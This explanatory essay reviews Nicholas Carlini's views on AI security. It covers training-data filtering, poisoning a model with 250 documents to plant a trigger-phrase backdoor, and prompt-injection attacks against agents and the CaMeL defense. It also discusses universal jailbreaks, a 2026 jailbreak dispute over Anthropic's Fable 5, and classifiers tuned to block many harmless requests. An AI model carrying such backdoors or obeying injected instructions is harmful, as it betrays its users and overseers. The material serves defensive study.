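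In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the data. A milder version used a second model to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and had no visible effect on the models' performance in other subjects.

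The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

But Carlini was right about the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke, largely prevented this, though no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. How much this matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without the model. A model would help more by explaining and connecting many passages, which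 their multiple-choice questions don't measure.

His worry about innocent models also has some support. Earlier researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

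Ten thousand steps is still not many. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that they cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the bigger obstacle. Others spent more than $200,000 making the dataset and tests they used, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The evidence is also limited because their models were small and had no chat training, and the team tested its own defense. Filtering is still the most promising of these safeguards, because it removes the knowledge, while the others mostly obstruct access to it.

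### How much poison does a model need?

An attacker can also tamper with the training data. Carlini recalled that poisoning an image classifier once took about 1% of the data, because the bad examples had to look correctly labeled to human curators. When developers began training on unchecked material from the web, a couple of hundred mislabeled images were enough. For language models, the best estimate at the time of the interview was 0.1% of the data. In a training set of a trillion tokens, that is a billion tokens, which is probably more than an attacker could plant.

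He suspected the true figure was much lower. If changing one belief took a thousandth of the data, he reasoned, a model could only know a thousand things, and models obviously know more. The argument is loose, since one document can teach many things, but it correctly suggested a lower figure. He thought attackers might need cleverer methods to reach it.

Larger models did not need more poisoned documents than smaller ones, at least for a simple attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), on which Carlini was a senior adviser, describes training 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The team scattered poisoned documents at random through the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behavior was writing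 gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%, roughly 600 times less than the old estimate. If the number of documents needed stays constant, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because the attacker has more places to hide the same few documents. Nobody knows whether it stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

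Making a model produce gibberish is also easier than giving it the false beliefs Carlini had in mind, and he stressed that poison must survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues didn't test that directly. In a separate experiment, they poisoned the fine-tuning stage so that a model would answer harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But when they planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German and then continued training on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

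## How did Carlini think frontier models could be secured, and how has that held up?

Carlini didn't expect anyone to make the models themselves secure soon. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, his "median prediction" was that they would stay about as easy to attack as they were in early 2025, so companies would have to build systems that can cope with a model's mistakes. He still hoped for a new idea, perhaps from models that reason before they answer, but he wasn't optimistic.

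Companies already treat people this way. A programmer who wants to add code to a shared project usually needs a colleague's approval, which catches honest mistakes and makes sabotage harder. Carlini's example for AI was an agent that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent of this kind, stopped at login pages and asked the user what to do. But the model decided when to stop, so an attacker could try to persuade it not to. Carlini would put the rule in the ordinary software that does the typing. A web page's code normally marks password boxes, so the software can block the agent from typing in them and leave that to the user, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to try.

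This reduces usefulness somewhat, because the user has to step in. It also fails on a website with a custom password box that lacks the usual mark.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini and others proposed in 2025, extends this idea to everything an agent does. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a "privileged" language model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, which ordinary software then runs. A "quarantined" model reads emails, web pages and anything else an attacker might have written, but can't use any tools.

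Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting. The plan might be to read the messages in a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel may trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. But the plan already exists, so the attacker can't add a step that forwards the user's files.

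CaMeL deals with the false address by labeling every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short policy written in ordinary code checks these labels and allows or blocks the action. A policy might block any message to an address that came from an untrusted source. That would stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate task, since Bob's real address comes from the same source.

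This is why CaMeL makes agents less useful. AgentDojo, a common benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on it. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but even without attacks CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while the competing system completed 59. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. The adaptation may explain part of the gap, and a competitor has little reason to make CaMeL perform well. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also found a substantial loss of usefulness.

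How well CaMeL protects an agent depends on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal policies but never against its strict ones. Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool, and Tallam and Miller expect this to become hard to manage in a company with hundreds of tools.

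They also point out that CaMeL doesn't check what the agent tells its user, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction that the user might follow. Information can also leak indirectly. If a plan loads a web page a secret number of times, whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting visits.

Asking the user to confirm every doubtful action would recover some usefulness, but people stop reading the warnings. Labenz had started ignoring his backyard camera's alerts because it kept reporting squirrels as people. Carlini said programmers who get a thousand warnings from their tools turn them all off, including the few that matter.

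Even so, CaMeL has an advantage over most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. It protects the plan without relying on a model to recognize an attack, so a cleverer prompt injection doesn't automatically defeat that protection.

### Layers, and the comparison with AES

CaMeL doesn't help against jailbreaks, because it treats the user as trusted. For cases like this, Carlini recommended defense in depth, which means stacking several imperfect protections so that an attacker must get past all of them. He said this is what works in practice.

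How well layering defenses works depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1³). If the same attacks get past all three, one in ten still does. Carlini himself worried that someone might find a fundamentally different kind of attack that gets past every layer at once.

Labenz suggested that layering defenses might also make the attacker's output worse. He described an experiment in which researchers tried to make a model write database queries without setting off detectors that watched its internal activity. They could evade one detector with hardly any loss of quality, but when they evaded detectors on every layer of the network, the queries were bad. That matters for the most dangerous uses, where an attacker needs the model to do the task well as well as comply.

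Carlini compared defense in depth to AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in many repeated rounds. An attacker can get past a few rounds but not all of them. Some other kinds of encryption rest on a single assumption, for example that factoring large numbers is hard, and mathematicians can prove that the encryption holds if the assumption does. AES has no such proof. Its defenders can show that particular known attacks fail, but otherwise people trust it because the best cryptographers have attacked it for about 25 years without success. (An attack that AI found in July 2026 works only on a version with fewer rounds.)

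Carlini therefore thinks people might one day build a robust AI system by fixing one weakness after another, without fully knowing why it works. He would prefer to know why a defense works, since an unexplained one might fail tomorrow. He also thinks AI models are harder to secure than ciphers, because they have to be useful first, while a cipher only has to be secure.

Cryptographers also have far higher standards. Breaking AES with a 128-bit key should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Because attacks only get better, cryptographers would call an attack that took 2¹²⁷ steps a break, even though that is about 10³⁸ and far beyond any computer. Carlini guesses that a government could manage about 2⁸⁰. The most robust image classifier on the public leaderboard misclassifies a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and is considered a success. Cryptographers have also had 25 years to study AES, while AI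 companies replace their models every few months. AES shows that security without a proof is possible, but the comparison gives little reason to think that AI companies are close to it.

### Stopping universal jailbreaks first

When Carlini and Labenz spoke, Anthropic was inviting the public to break its Constitutional Classifiers, smaller models that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers. The contest had eight levels, and Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could pass them all with one universal jailbreak. Labenz wondered why Anthropic made the task so demanding, since a single dangerous answer would be bad enough.

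Carlini could only guess at the company's reasons, but he thought the goal was sensible. Stopping every jailbreak seems out of reach. A universal jailbreak is especially dangerous because its inventor can post it online for people with no skill to paste into any request. Without one, each attacker has to work on each request separately. Attackers of ordinary software already have to find a new flaw in each program, because no "sequence of magic bytes" breaks them all. He stressed that preventing universal jailbreaks solves only part of the problem and wouldn't be enough to protect national secrets.

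During the interview, Labenz looked up the score. One person had passed all eight levels, but with different jailbreaks. By the end, four people had passed them all, one with a universal jailbreak. Carlini had praised Anthropic for inviting attacks instead of just asserting that its defense worked. (He joined the company soon afterwards, so he may not have been a neutral judge.)

### The Fable 5 dispute

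The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks became a political question in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model, and three days later both were offline. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organizations could use it, to defend software against attack.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to warn that people could jailbreak the models. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. The government then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users'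 nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, called the jailbreak narrow and non-universal. It consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, and it relied on defense in depth to make them narrow or expensive and to catch the people using them. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

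The government described the danger differently. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned that this risk was unacceptable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the warning. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem as not real, while a source close to the company said Anthropic never refused to fix it.

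Anthropic sent Carlini to Washington that weekend with Logan Graham, who leads its testing of models for dangerous abilities, and Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026). Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet all three on Monday, 15 June.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models came back the next day, though Mythos was still available only to selected organizations. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but independent security experts also told the administration that other leading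 models had the same problem.

Anthropic seems to have been right that this jailbreak gave attackers little, but it still had to change its safeguards. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Security Agency had rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. But that figure covers only one known attack, and the twelve-defense test showed that such figures are a poor guide to how well a defense will stop new ones.

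The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them still wouldn't reach anything dangerous. Carlini had described this tradeoff in 2025, saying a company might accept annoying some users, who would have to rephrase their questions, to make sure its classifier never let a truly dangerous answer through.

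Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Carlini argued for stopping universal jailbreaks first because of the same concerns about breadth and easy sharing. Amazon's jailbreak would score low at least on how much it adds, because weaker models could do the same things.

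### Can language models do Carlini's job?

Defense in depth needs people who can tell which layers work, and Labenz asked whether AI could provide more of that expertise. Carlini answered, "basically not yet". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 75 implementations of defenses for image classifiers. The models were given the implementations with descriptions of how the defenses worked, and had to write programs that produced adversarial examples against them. Researchers publish papers on this same task, and anyone can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy.

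Of these implementations, 24 came from a self-study course, for which published defenses had been rewritten to make them easy to analyze. The other 51 used real research code. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on real code broke 21% of those implementations and 54% of the course versions, so testing the two agents only on the course versions would have led to choosing the wrong one for real code.

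People also struggle to run research code. The team found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the defenses from only 46 of them to run. Carlini thinks the core of security work is taking an ugly system that nobody understands and finding the one part that matters. When he rewrites a defense as 20 clear lines, he has already done most of that work. Even giving the models an earlier paper that explained how to break a defense didn't help them much.

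Those scores come from models that are now old. The paper also warned that models might be much better at attacking ordinary software, since the internet has thousands of tutorials on that and few on adversarial examples. By June 2026, Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. This is a company's claim about its own product, and it doesn't show how Mythos would do on Carlini's benchmark. But it suggests that messy code is no longer the obstacle it was in early 2025.

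Labenz asked whether automating attacks might itself be dangerous. Carlini mentioned the Morris worm, a program that took down much of the early internet and may have escaped by accident from its author's experiments. He thinks researchers should show that an attack is possible without turning it into a weapon. He said a model with superhuman skill at adversarial examples wouldn't do much harm, because hardly any systems rely on resisting them. An agent that could break into any system would be different, and he said rapid progress could convince him in a year or two that this was a real problem.

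### Open weights

Such an agent would matter most if anyone could download it. Carlini favored open-weight models, mainly because he feared that a few people would otherwise control abilities that nobody else has. He said models would only need to get somewhat better, not superhuman, to create this danger, and that some people have always liked to accumulate power. He also thought openness had so far been only good for computer security.

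Carlini doubts that anyone can make a powerful tool that works only for good purposes. Nobody has built a hammer like that, or a compiler (the software that turns code into working programs) that accepts only harmless code. Cryptographers are studying indistinguishability obfuscation, which could in principle let people run a model on their own computers without being able to look inside it or change it. It is nowhere near practical for frontier models, and users could still try to jailbreak the obfuscated model.

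His historical example is encryption. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and limited exported products to 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. Officials worried about terrorists communicating in secret, but Carlini says they overlooked online banking and dissidents who needed privacy. He thinks giving everyone strong encryption was clearly right. But he admits the choice was easier then, because encryption can't do more than keep messages perfectly secret, while nobody knows how capable AI models will become.

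In 2026 the government used export controls again, this time on AI models, and they took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch the models off. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have copied it, and an attacker running one also avoids Fable's classifiers and monitoring. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, so at least this ability was already available to foreigners whatever the government did about Fable.

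Labenz worried that open-weight models had been safe only because they were weak. Nobody could reliably control what people did with them, so their past safety would be a poor guide if they became powerful before anyone solved that problem. Carlini agreed. Labenz also doubted that mandatory testing would help much, since developers would probably pay the testers, as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

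Carlini said a "magic box" that could break into any government system would probably change his mind about openness. Even then he wasn't sure, because defenders could use the box to find and fix all their own flaws first. Mythos 5 is much closer to that box than anything available when he spoke, though public evidence doesn't show that it can do as much. Anthropic gives it to selected organizations for the defensive purpose he had in mind. But this also lets a company and a government decide who gets one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world, which is the kind of concentration of power he feared.

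Carlini's job at Anthropic doesn't show that he has changed his mind. In 2025 he said that anyone completely certain of either answer was overconfident. He expected the next two years to make things much clearer, but wondered whether that would be too late.
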